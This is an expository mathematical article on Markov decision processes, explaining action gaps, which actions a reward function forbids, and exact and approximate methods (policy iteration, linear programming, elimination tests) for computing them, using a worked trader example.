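# Computing the actions that every optimal policy of a reward function avoids

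## Rewards, policies and optimal values: the background and a small example

A reward function assigns a number to each action that an agent can take in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from such numbers by trial and error, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. The reward function contains no commands, but it forbids an action in a given situation if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal from every starting point takes that action there.

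Designers write rewards, but people mostly judge the resulting behaviour by what a system must not do, and it is hard to translate between the two. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home-care robot. A reward for finishing its tasks quickly is easy to write, but writing one that also respects the household's norms about the order in which things should happen is "full of pitfalls". It is also hard to infer the norms from a finished reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022), in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, worry about a self-driving car whose reward function implicitly allows it to endanger other drivers for the sake of its passengers.

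### Markov decision processes

Rewards are usually defined on a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty that grew out of operations research in the 1950s. A finite MDP has a finite set of states and, for each state s, a finite set of actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the process moves to state s′ after action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s. A discount factor sets how much a delayed reward counts.

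The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical version of the standard example, a robot on a grid. The states are the cells of the grid and the actions are up, down, left and right. The robot gets a positive reward for reaching a charging station, a negative reward for hitting a wall, and a small negative reward for every ordinary step, which favours short routes. On a slippery floor, the action "right" might move the robot right with probability 0.8 and up or down with probability 0.1 each. These transition probabilities describe what happens after the robot chooses an action.

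*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) lets the set of actions vary from state to state, whereas grid worlds usually offer the same four actions everywhere. The example below requires action sets that vary.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems because, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, one can always enlarge the state to include whatever part of the past matters. For example, if it matters whether the robot has already inspected a room, then "in the corridor, room inspected" and "in the corridor, room not inspected" are two separate states.

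The standard way to model a process that stops is to add an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0 at every step. The same formulas then apply whether or not the task ends.

An agent that acts for many steps collects a stream of rewards, and comparing streams requires a single number for each. That number is the discounted return,

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and, in what follows, strictly below 1. Murphy gives it two jobs. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and it puts more weight on rewards that arrive soon. The second effect can be mild: at γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps of delay and 0.84 if it comes after 17. Another reading of the same number is that the process has a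 chance of 1 − γ of breaking off at each step, so that later rewards count for less because they may never come.

At γ = 0 an agent considers only the immediate reward. As Barto points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, taking the largest immediate reward can cut off access to later ones, so the agent can end up with less reward in the long run. Forbidden actions are hard to spot mostly because whether an action is a mistake depends on what it leads to, which may not be clear from its immediate reward.

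### Policies and their values

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either the action to take (a deterministic policy) or a probability for each action (a random policy). Either way, it depends only on the current state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, cite the classical result that there is always a policy of this kind that does at least as well as any rule that uses the full history.

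Two functions measure how good a policy π is. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted return for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes a, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π from then on. Each function determines the other:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The first line averages over the policy's randomness. The second adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over all possible s′.

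The optimal value V*(s) is the best value that any policy achieves from s, and Q*(s, a) is the best value achievable from s when the first action is a. A policy is optimal if it achieves V*(s) from every state s. Every finite MDP has such a policy, because a better choice in one state can't lower the value of another. This is because each state's value is a reward plus a weighted sum of other states' values, with weights that are never negative. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, credit Richard Bellman's 1957 work with the result that an optimal policy exists and can be chosen to be deterministic. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share the same V* and Q*.

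Bellman's name is also on the equation that pins these functions down. In the Bellman optimality equation, the average over the policy's choices gives way to a maximum:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

The bracket is Q*(s, a), so the equation amounts to V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s, a), which means the value of a state is the value of the best action in it. Although the unknown V* appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Belomestny and colleagues derive this from a shrinking property. If we put two different guesses for V* through the right-hand side, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses. If both guesses were solutions, the right-hand side would return them unchanged, so their largest difference would be at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that difference must be zero, and the two solutions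 must be the same. The standard methods for computing V* when an MDP is too big to solve by hand rely on the same property.

### The gap of an action

What an action costs, compared with the best one available, is the difference

gap of a in s = V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Under an optimal policy, V minus Q is never negative, and it is zero for a best action. This quantity has several names in reinforcement learning. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls it the "value gap". Murphy's "advantage" is Q minus V, so for an optimal policy it is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

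The gap measures the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Taking a at every opportunity can lose more, as Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) show with a small example in *Increasing the Action Gap*. An agent can eat cake, for a reward of 1 and an even chance of landing in a permanently bad state, or abstain, for a reward of 0, and choose again. They set the value of the bad state so that abstaining is optimal, with value 0, and eating once before abstaining forever is worth −ε, for some small ε > 0. The gap of eating is therefore ε. Eating at every opportunity is worth −ε/(1 − γ/2), which at γ = 0.9 is about −1.8ε, a loss of nearly twice the gap. Repeating an action never loses less than the gap, because no behaviour after the first time can do better than optimal behaviour.

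An action is permitted if its gap is zero and forbidden if its gap is positive. A deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it chooses a permitted action in every state, and *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) includes a short proof of this.

### A trader with a crate of goods

A trader at the Farm with a crate of goods has three options. Selling the goods there earns a reward of 1 and ends the process. Travelling earns 0 and leads to the Market. Discarding the goods earns 0 and ends the process. At the Market, the trader can sell at a high price for a reward of 3 or at a low price for a reward of 2, and both end the process. The end is an absorbing state with value 0, since it gives no further reward. All actions are deterministic, and the discount factor is 0.9.

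The values come out by working backwards. At the Market nothing follows either sale, so each action value is just the reward:

Q*(Market, sell dear) = 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3

Q*(Market, sell cheap) = 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2

The better of the two gives V*(Market) = 3, and selling cheap has a gap of 3 − 2 = 1. With the Market's value in hand, the Farm follows:

Q*(Farm, travel) = 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

Q*(Farm, sell) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

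Q*(Farm, discard) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

So V*(Farm) = 2.7, and the gaps at the Farm are 0 for travelling, 1.7 for selling and 2.7 for discarding.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to | Q* | Gap | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | travel | 0 | Market | 2.7 | 0 | permitted |
| Farm | sell | 1 | end | 1 | 1.7 | forbidden |
| Farm | discard | 0 | end | 0 | 2.7 | forbidden |
| Market | sell dear | 3 | end | 3 | 0 | permitted |
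| Market | sell cheap | 2 | end | 2 | 1 | forbidden |

This reward forbids three actions: selling at the Farm, discarding the goods, and selling cheap at the Market.

The reward column alone doesn't show which actions are forbidden. Travelling and discarding both earn 0, but travelling is the only permitted action at the Farm and discarding is the worst one there. Selling cheap is forbidden even though it earns 2, more than any action at the Farm. The designer's table contains no negative rewards, and each of the three forbidden actions is ruled out only because a better one was available.

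The example is small enough that we can also check the result by brute force. There are three actions at the Farm and two at the Market, so there are six deterministic policies. Starting from the Farm, travelling and then selling dear is worth 2.7, and travelling and then selling cheap is worth 1.8. The two policies that sell at the Farm are worth 1 there, and the two that discard are worth 0, regardless of which action they choose at the Market. Only the policy that travels and then sells dear reaches both 2.7 at the Farm and 3 at the Market.

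Random policies do no better. Suppose the trader flips a fair coin between travelling and selling at the Farm, and another between the two prices at the Market. The Market is then worth 2.5 to this trader, travelling is worth 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, and the Farm is worth the average of 2.25 and 1, which is 1.625. Even a slight chance of a forbidden action lowers the value. If a trader always sells at the higher price at the Market, but sells at the Farm one time in ten and otherwise travels, the Farm is worth 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.53. This is 0.17 below the optimal value of 2.7, and the difference equals the probability of the forbidden action times its gap. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to learning algorithms that never let any action's probability fall to zero. In every episode that starts in a state with a positive-gap action, such an algorithm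 falls short of the optimal value by at least that gap times the smallest probability it allows.

Changing the transition probabilities can change which actions are forbidden, even if the rewards for the trader's five actions stay the same. The example so far has no chance events. Suppose instead that the road is unsafe, so that the trader reaches the Market with probability p and otherwise loses the crate, which ends the process with no reward. Travelling is now worth 0.9 × p × 3 = 2.7p. At p = 0.8 this is 2.16, so selling at the Farm is still forbidden, but the gap falls from 1.7 to 1.16. When p is below about 0.37, travelling is worth less than the 1 from selling immediately. At p = 0.3, for example, travelling is worth 0.81, so it is forbidden with a gap of 0.19, and selling at the Farm is permitted.

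## What it means for a reward to forbid an action

A policy, whether deterministic or random, is optimal from every state exactly when it gives positive probability only to permitted actions, which are those with gap zero. We can therefore find the forbidden actions one state at a time, without listing any policies.

### The loss of a policy is a sum of gaps

The proof starts from what a policy π loses compared with optimal behaviour. Taking action a in state s and then following π is worth Q^π(s, a), and its shortfall from the optimum splits into two parts:

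V*(s) − Q^π(s, a) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + [Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)]

The first bracket is the gap of a. In the second, the immediate reward cancels, which leaves γ times the expected loss from the next state onwards. That loss splits in the same way, and so does the one after it. Averaging over the policy's choices and the transitions gives

V*(s) − V^π(s) = E[ g₀ + γ g₁ + γ² g₂ + … ]

where g₀ is the gap of the first action π takes, g₁ the gap of the second, and so on, and E stands for the expected value. After n steps, the part still to be split carries a factor γⁿ. Losses in a finite MDP are bounded, so that part shrinks to nothing.

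We can check the formula on the trader who flips a fair coin in both states. The Farm is worth 1.625 to this trader, which is 1.075 below the optimum. The coin flip at the Farm accounts for 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.85 of this gap. The trader reaches the Market half the time, one step later, and sells cheap there half the time, which adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.225 and brings the total to 1.075.

Both directions of the claim now follow. If π uses only gap-zero actions, every term of the sum is zero and π achieves V* in every state. If π gives some probability to an action with a positive gap in state s, its value from s is below V*(s) by at least that probability times the gap, so it isn't optimal from s. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* proves an equivalent statement for randomized policies with a similar step-by-step sum. The formula also holds for policies that remember the past, so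 memory doesn't reduce the loss from taking a forbidden action.

### Optimal policies are combinations of permitted actions

A deterministic policy is therefore optimal exactly when it picks a permitted action in every state. Feinberg and He state this as a well-known fact. With ten states and two permitted actions in each, there are 1,024 deterministic optimal policies, but a list of twenty state-action pairs describes them all.

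The combination rule can fail without discounting. Ortner (2005), in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, gives a two-state example for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an infinite future. In each state the agent can stay for a reward of 1, or move, which earns 0 and leads to either state with equal probability. An agent that stays in one state and moves in the other soon settles in the state where it stays, so its long-run average is 1, the best possible. There are two such policies, one for each state, so every action belongs to some optimal policy. But the policy that combines their moving actions, and so always moves, earns an average of 0, the worst possible.

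With discounting at γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. Moving therefore has a gap of 1 and is forbidden in both states. Losing a finite number of rewards lowers the discounted return but not the average reward per step. Ortner proves that combinations do stay optimal under average reward if the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy.

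### Optimal from one start state

Many tasks begin in a known state, and a designer may only care about doing well from there. *Markov Decision Problems* defines optimality for one initial state at a time, and notes that a complete plan then contains a lot of irrelevant information, because it also covers other starting points and what would have followed from actions the decision maker never takes.

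Suppose the trader's discount factor is 0.2 instead of 0.9. Travelling is now worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, less than the 1 from selling at once, so travelling is forbidden with a gap of 0.4. A policy that sells at the Farm earns the best possible value from the Farm whatever it prescribes for the Market, even selling cheap, because the trader never gets there.

| State | Action | Gap at γ = 0.2 | Prescribed by some policy optimal from every state | Prescribed by some policy optimal from the Farm | Taken by such a policy after starting at the Farm |
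|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | travel | 0.4 | no | no | no |
| Farm | sell | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Farm | discard | 1 | no | no | no |
| Market | sell dear | 0 | yes | yes | never |
| Market | sell cheap | 1 | no | yes | never |

The exact rule, for any γ above 0, is that no policy optimal from the start state ever takes action a in state s if a has a positive gap there, or if no sequence of permitted actions can lead from the start to s. The sum of gaps explains why. A policy that is optimal from the start has a total loss of zero, so every action it actually takes has gap zero, and it only gets to states that permitted actions lead to. Nothing else is ruled out, because a policy that randomises over all the permitted actions is optimal and takes each remaining pair with positive probability. (At γ = 0 only the first action counts, and the agent may do anything afterwards.)

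Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) give an intermediate definition in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. It requires a policy to be optimal after every history that some policy could bring about. The trader could have travelled, so this definition covers the Market and rules out selling cheap there.

For a list of prohibitions, optimality from every state is the more useful standard, because agents sometimes end up in states that an optimal policy would avoid. A trader who sets out for the Market by mistake at γ = 0.2 should still sell at the high price on arrival. Optimality from one start state is the right standard for predicting which actions an observer would see. At γ = 0.9, the two standards forbid the same actions for a trader starting at the Farm, because the permitted action there leads to the Market.

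### What one computed policy leaves out

A program that solves an MDP usually returns one action per state. Lee distinguishes this action from the full set of best actions, from which the program picks one by a fixed tie-breaking rule. If selling at the Farm earned 2.7 instead of 1, selling and travelling would both have a gap of zero at γ = 0.9, and a program that takes the first best action on its list would return only one.

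A deterministic policy takes one action in each state and avoids the rest. If it is optimal, it avoids every forbidden action, but it may also avoid permitted ones. We therefore need the gaps of the actions it avoids to tell which of them the reward forbids.

### Penalties and prohibitions

An action can have a negative reward without being forbidden. Suppose the trader pays a toll of 0.5 to travel, and γ is again 0.9. Travelling now has a reward of −0.5 and is worth −0.5 + 2.7 = 2.2, which still beats selling at the Farm. Travelling is therefore the only permitted action at the Farm, even though it is the only action with a negative reward. The reward would forbid travelling only if the toll exceeded 1.7.

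An example in *Markov Decision Problems* has a much larger mismatch. In the first of three states, one action earns 5 and keeps the process there, and the other earns 10 and leads to the second state. The second state earns another 10, then leads back to the first with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the third, where the process stays forever and earns −100 per step. At γ = 0.9, always taking the first action is worth 50. Taking the second once and acting optimally afterwards is worth about −706, so it has a gap of about 756 despite its higher immediate reward. The only action in the third state earns −100 but is permitted, because a gap compares an action with its alternatives and this one has none.

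### Derived prohibitions and hard constraints

A reward forbids an action only as long as it makes another action better. If the price at the Farm rises from 1 to 3, selling there becomes permitted and travelling becomes forbidden. A hard constraint, such as removing an action from those available in a state, holds whatever the reward is.

A very large penalty can look like a hard constraint, but it behaves differently when the bad outcome is only a risk. Take the unsafe road again, with a probability q that the trader loses the crate on the way, and suppose the designer gives that loss a reward of −1000, which arrives one step after setting out. Travelling is then worth

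0.9 × [3(1 − q) − 1000q] = 2.7 − 902.7q

which is more than the 1 from selling at the Farm whenever q is below about 0.0019. A trader who maximises this reward will accept a risk of one in a thousand. For any particular q above zero, a large enough penalty forbids travelling, but no finite penalty does so for every q.

Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a preference that bans an unacceptable event absolutely. It ranks plans with no chance of the event by their expected utility. All other plans rank below these, and the greater the chance of the event, the lower the plan ranks. No reward function can express this preference over all possible gambles, because an absolute ban has no break-even point. Under expected reward, there is always a small enough chance of disaster (q ≈ 0.0019 here) at which gambling on a good outcome is exactly as good as the safe option.

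### When no optimal policy exists

A finite MDP always has an optimal policy, but an infinite one may not. Suppose that at the Market the trader can name any price from 2 up to, but not including, 3. The achievable values approach 3 without reaching it. If we let V*(Market) be this limit, 3, then every price x has a positive gap of 3 − x. So no policy is optimal at the Market, and therefore none is optimal from every state.

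Because there are now no optimal policies, the statement "no optimal policy takes this action" is true of every action, including travelling at the Farm. If we define forbidden actions by that statement, the reward forbids everything. The gap is more informative. Travelling is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which plans from the Farm can approach but not exceed, so its gap is zero and it stays permitted. But every price still has a positive gap, so the trader has no permitted price. We can fix this with a small tolerance. If we forbid only actions with gaps above 0.01, prices of 2.99 and up are permitted.

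Gaps can also mislead in the other direction. Hordijk and Tijms (1972), in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, construct a problem with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Restated with rewards instead of costs, the agent in state i can stop and collect (1 − 1/i) γ⁻ⁱ, or wait, earn nothing and move to state i + 1. The factor γ⁻ⁱ cancels the discounting, so stopping later is always worth more. Seen from state 1 with γ = 0.9, stopping in state 10 is worth 1.00, stopping in state 100 is worth 1.10, and the limit is about 1.11. Waiting one more step never lowers the limit the agent can approach, so its gap is zero in every state, but an agent that always waits never earns anything.

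The sum of gaps fails here because the prizes are unbounded. The proof requires the leftover term, which is γⁿ times the remaining loss, to approach zero as n grows. In this problem the remaining loss grows as fast as γⁿ falls, so the term does not approach zero.

Feinberg and Kasyanov (2021), in *MDPs with Setwise Continuous Transition Probabilities*, give conditions that exclude both failures while allowing infinitely many states and actions. Rewards must be bounded above, which rules out the growing prizes. In each state, for any given amount, the actions that earn at least that amount must form a compact set, which for prices means a closed and bounded set. The Market would meet this condition if 3 itself were an allowed price. The probabilities of the next state must also vary continuously with the action. Under these conditions, every state has at least one best action, and a deterministic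 policy is optimal exactly when it picks a best action in every state.

An optimal policy may also not exist when a designer combines several rewards through a utility function. *Optimising Utility Functions in MOMDPs* looks for conditions that guarantee that one does.

### Forbidden actions without a reward

Forbidden actions can be defined without numerical rewards. Colaço Carr and colleagues start from a preference relation that ranks probability distributions over whole courses of events. They have in mind systems trained on people's comparisons between outcomes, including language models. Their processes last a finite number of steps, and policies may depend on the entire history.

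A complete and transitive ranking does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists, even in a finite problem. In one of their examples there are two steps, and chance alone decides what the agent observes after each. Under the ranking, using one of the actions is good if the process is certain to begin with a particular history, and bad otherwise. No history is certain at the start, so the best plan never uses the action. Once that history has happened, using the action is better. No policy is optimal at both moments, so "every optimal policy" again refers to nothing.

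The missing condition is consistency, which means that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B inside a larger gamble never makes the gamble worse. The paper proves that, under this condition, a deterministic optimal policy exists and each history has a set of optimal actions that stays the same whichever optimal policy the agent follows afterwards. A deterministic policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from these sets, just as with a reward.

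Colaço Carr and colleagues also state this last result for random policies, but consistency is too weak for those. For example, a ranking that only distinguishes plans with some chance of success from plans with none satisfies consistency. Under this ranking, a coin flip between an action that succeeds and one that fails is as good as the successful action, so an optimal policy can give probability to an action outside the optimal set. A stronger condition, which they call convexity, prevents this by requiring that if B is strictly better than A, replacing A with B in a gamble makes the gamble strictly better.

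Some rankings satisfy convexity even though no reward function produces them. One such ranking compares plans by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. For example, a trader might first minimise the chance of losing the crate on the road and then maximise money. The original reward still permits travelling when the probability of loss is 0.2, but this ranking forbids it at any probability above zero. It also forbids discarding the goods, because selling them is just as safe and earns more.

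Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an agent with limited memory can behave optimally exactly when the optimal sets of all the histories it cannot tell apart share at least one action. Suppose the trader hears one of two reports, that the road is fairly safe (a 0.8 chance of arriving) or that it is dangerous (a 0.3 chance), and then forgets which. The original reward permits only travelling after the first report and only selling at the Farm after the second, so whatever the trader does is forbidden after one of them. If the two reports were equally likely, travelling would be worth 1.485 on average and selling 1, so the forgetful trader would do best to travel, even though the reward forbids it after the second report.

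## Computing the forbidden actions, exactly and from approximate values

Once we have V*, we can find every forbidden action in one pass through the MDP. For each action a in each state s, we compute Q*(s, a) from V* and check whether the gap V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is positive. Almost all of the computation goes into finding V*, so much of this section covers how much we can determine about the forbidden actions without it.

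### Policy iteration

The classic exact method is policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960. It starts from any deterministic policy π and computes its values V^π exactly by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Then, in each state, it switches to an action with the largest Q^π, keeping the current action if it is already among the best. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. At that point V^π satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V*.

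Suppose the trader starts by discarding the goods at the Farm and selling cheap at the Market. This policy is worth 0 at the Farm and 2 at the Market. Travelling from the Farm is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which beats selling there for 1, so the trader switches to travelling at the Farm and selling dear at the Market. The new policy is worth 2.7 at the Farm and 3 at the Market, and no further switch improves it. The pass through the actions then gives the gaps of 1.7, 2.7 and 1 found earlier.

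The arithmetic needs to be exact because rounding to sixteen digits can turn a tie into a gap of 10⁻¹⁶, and the pass would then mark a permitted action as forbidden. Working in fractions avoids this when the rewards, probabilities and discount factor are themselves fractions.

### The linear program and its slack

Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, also gives V*. Choose a positive weight w(s) for every state, with the weights adding up to 1, and solve

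minimise Σ w(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.

The unknowns are the numbers V(s). Any V that meets the constraints is at least as large as V* in every state. Under any policy, the constraints make V(s) at least the expected first reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Applying them again at the next state shows that V(s) is at least the expected discounted sum of the first two rewards plus γ² times the expected V of the state reached after two steps. As this is repeated, the term containing V approaches zero, so V(s) is at least the value of every policy, and therefore at least V*(s). V* also meets the constraints, so it is the smallest solution, and because every weight is positive, it is the only minimizer.

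The slack of a constraint is the amount by which its left side exceeds its right side. At V = V*, the slack for the pair (s, a) is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which is the gap of a in s. A linear programming solver that returns the slacks therefore gives all the gaps.

For the trader, write F and M for the values of the Farm and the Market, fix the value of the end at 0, and give both states a weight of one half:

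minimise ½F + ½M

subject to F ≥ 0.9M, F ≥ 1, F ≥ 0, M ≥ 3, M ≥ 2.

The solution is M = 3 and F = 2.7, and the slacks are the trader's five gaps. For example, the constraint for selling at the Farm has a slack of 2.7 − 1 = 1.7.

### Visit frequencies

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first and the same optimal total. Here the dual has a variable d(s, a) for each state and action:

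maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a)

subject to Σₐ d(s, a) = w(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′) for every state s, with every d(s, a) ≥ 0.

If w(s) is the probability of starting in s, then d(s, a) is a discounted visit frequency, the expected number of times the agent takes a in s, with a visit after t steps counted as γᵗ. The constraint requires the visits to s, on the left, to equal the starts in s plus the arrivals from the previous step, discounted by γ. Summing the constraint over all states shows that the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives the same total for much more general state spaces.

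The trader's optimal frequencies are 0.5 for travelling and 0.95 for selling dear. The 0.95 is the sum of 0.5 for starting at the Market and 0.9 × 0.5 for arriving from the Farm. The remaining 8.55 of the total of 10 is spent in the end state. The reward collected is 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, which equals ½ × 2.7 + ½ × 3.

The two programs meet in one identity. For any policy with frequencies d,

Σ w(s) V*(s) − Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) × gap(s, a).

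This is the sum of gaps from the previous section, grouped by state and action instead of by time. The left side is the policy's loss, which is zero exactly when every product on the right is zero. An optimal policy therefore has zero frequency wherever the gap is positive, a property called complementary slackness. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) derives this property for problems with a fixed number of steps, as well as the converse, that any feasible frequencies that are positive only for best actions are optimal.

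Complementary slackness allows the frequency and the gap to both be zero. If selling at the Farm earned 2.7, for example, one optimal solution would put all of the Farm's frequency on travelling and another would put it all on selling. Each solution gives a permitted action zero frequency, so a zero in a single solution doesn't prove that the action is forbidden.

Goldman and Tucker proved in 1956 that if a linear program has an optimal solution, then it and its dual have a pair of optimal solutions that is strictly complementary. This means that for each constraint, exactly one of the slack and the dual variable is positive. When the weights are positive, V* is the only optimal solution for the values, so the slacks are the gaps. Every action with gap zero therefore has positive frequency in some optimal solution, and the forbidden pairs are exactly those with zero frequency in every optimal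 solution. In an MDP we can also construct such a solution directly. A policy that picks at random among all the permitted actions is optimal, and it takes each of them with positive frequency because every state has positive starting weight.

### When all the weight sits on one state

The positive weights are doing real work in this argument. Put all the weight on the Farm and set γ = 0.2, so that selling at once is best. The program becomes

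minimise F subject to F ≥ 0.2M, F ≥ 1, F ≥ 0, M ≥ 3, M ≥ 2.

The minimum is F = 1, but M can now be anything from 3 to 5, because the Market no longer counts in the total. *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* gives the general result that the program is only guaranteed to recover V* in states with positive starting weight. The slacks also no longer reliably equal the gaps. At M = 4, selling dear has a slack of 1 but a gap of 0, and travelling has a slack of 0.2 but a gap of 0.4.

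The solution with M = 4 is the strictly complementary one. Selling at the Farm has zero slack and a frequency of 1. The other four actions, including selling dear, have positive slack, and their frequency is zero in every optimal solution. The actions with zero frequency in every optimal solution are now those that no policy optimal from the Farm ever takes, either because they lower the return or because the trader never reaches the state where they are available. To find the actions forbidden from every state, it is enough to give each state a small positive weight. The size of these weights does not affect V*.

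### Forbidden actions from bounds

Solving large problems exactly takes a lot of computation, and many methods only approach V*. A rough estimate of V* is often enough, because some actions are bad enough to be ruled out without the exact values.

Suppose we have a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on V*(s) in every state. Then Q*(s, a) is at most r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′). If this upper bound is below L(s), then Q*(s, a) is less than V*(s), so the action's gap is positive. James MacQueen published this test in 1967, in *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*. All later computations can skip an action that the test rules out. When MacQueen tried this on Howard's car replacement problem, a standard benchmark with 40 states and 41 actions in each, it cut the computation by at least 75 per cent.

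Permanent removal of an action depends on discounting. *A Test for Nonoptimal Actions in Undiscounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* describes a counterpart for undiscounted problems, which removes an action for one or more stages, after which the action may come back. Actions stop coming back as the computation converges.

The bounds have to come from somewhere. Grinold (1973), in *Elimination of Suboptimal Actions in Markov Decision Problems*, pointed out that they are easy to compute while solving the problem by linear programming or policy iteration. Sladký (2010), in *Identification of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a formula that starts from any trial values h at all. Sladký writes it for costs. For rewards, let

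B(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ] − h(s)

be the change in h(s) when we put h through the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once. Then, for every state,

h(s) + (smallest B)/(1 − γ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ h(s) + (largest B)/(1 − γ).

This is because B(s) is the most an agent in s can gain, relative to h, in one step. If the agent can gain at least m in every state, it can gain at least m + γm + γ²m + … = m/(1 − γ) in total, and if it can never gain more than m in one step, that sum is the most it can gain in total.

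During policy iteration, the natural trial values are V^π, the values of the current policy. No B is then negative, because the update can always keep the policy's own action, so V^π is the lower bound. For example, suppose the trader's current policy is to travel and then sell cheap, which is worth 1.8 at the Farm and 2 at the Market. One Bellman update leaves the Farm at 1.8 and raises the Market by 1, to 3. The largest B is 1, so V*(Farm) lies between 1.8 and 11.8, and V*(Market) between 2 and 12.

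These upper bounds are very loose, but they still rule out two of the three forbidden actions. Selling at the Farm and discarding both end the process, so we know their exact values, 1 and 0, which are both below 1.8. Selling cheap is not ruled out yet, because its value of 2 equals the lower bound at the Market. The next round of policy iteration switches to selling dear, which raises that lower bound to 3 and rules out selling cheap.

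### A test based on the size of the error

A single approximation v, together with a limit on its error, is enough for a similar test. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, state it in terms of the advantage of an action under v:

advantage of a in s = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s).

When v = V*, the advantage of a in s computed from v is minus the gap. Suppose v is within e of V* in every state. If the advantage computed from v is below −e(1 + γ), then no optimal policy takes a in s.

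The proof bounds how much the advantage changes when V* replaces v. The last term changes by at most e. The middle term is γ times an average of values that each change by at most e, so it changes by at most γe. The advantage therefore changes by at most e(1 + γ). If it was below −e(1 + γ) at v, it is still negative at V*, which means the gap is positive.

The same limit tells us when the test is sure to work. An action with gap g has an advantage under v of at most −g + e(1 + γ). This is below −e(1 + γ) whenever

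g > 2e(1 + γ).

Selling at the Farm has a gap of 1.7, and γ is 0.9. With e = 0.4, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.4 × 1.9 = 1.52, so the test is certain to catch selling. With e = 0.5, it is 1.9, and the test can miss. For example, if v is 2.2 at the Farm and 0.5 at the end, both off by 0.5, selling has an advantage of 1 + 0.45 − 2.2 = −0.75, which isn't below the threshold of −0.95. If the program instead fixes the end's value at 0, its true value, the advantage is at most −1.2 and the test catches selling. The test is certain to catch discarding, which has a gap of 2.7, when e is below about 0.71, and selling cheap, which has a gap of 1, when e is below about 0.26.

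The test needs e, but usually nobody knows the true error. Graur and colleagues use a standard bound: the error of v is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change that one Bellman update makes to it. This bound can be well above the true error. If v is 2.3 at the Farm, 2.8 at the Market and 0 at the end, the true error is 0.4. One update gives 2.52, 3 and 0, so the largest change is 0.22 and the bound is 2.2. With e = 2.2, the threshold is −4.18 and the test finds no forbidden actions. Running more updates before testing lowers the bound.

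### Approximate values and ties

Approximate values can prove that an action is forbidden, but they generally can't prove that two actions tie. Selling at the Farm would tie with travelling if it earned 2.7, but it would be forbidden, with a gap of 0.0001, if it earned 2.6999. Values accurate to within 0.01 are compatible with both rewards, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two cases. With more accurate values, the same problem arises at smaller gaps.

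We can still prove that an action is permitted if it is the last one left. Every state in a finite MDP has at least one best action, so once the test has ruled out selling cheap, selling dear must be permitted. So if every state has a single best action, approximate values are enough to find the whole forbidden set and to know that we have found it. Sladký proves the corresponding result for value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman update: when there is only one optimal policy and finitely many actions, the bounds eliminate every action that policy doesn't take in a finite number of steps.

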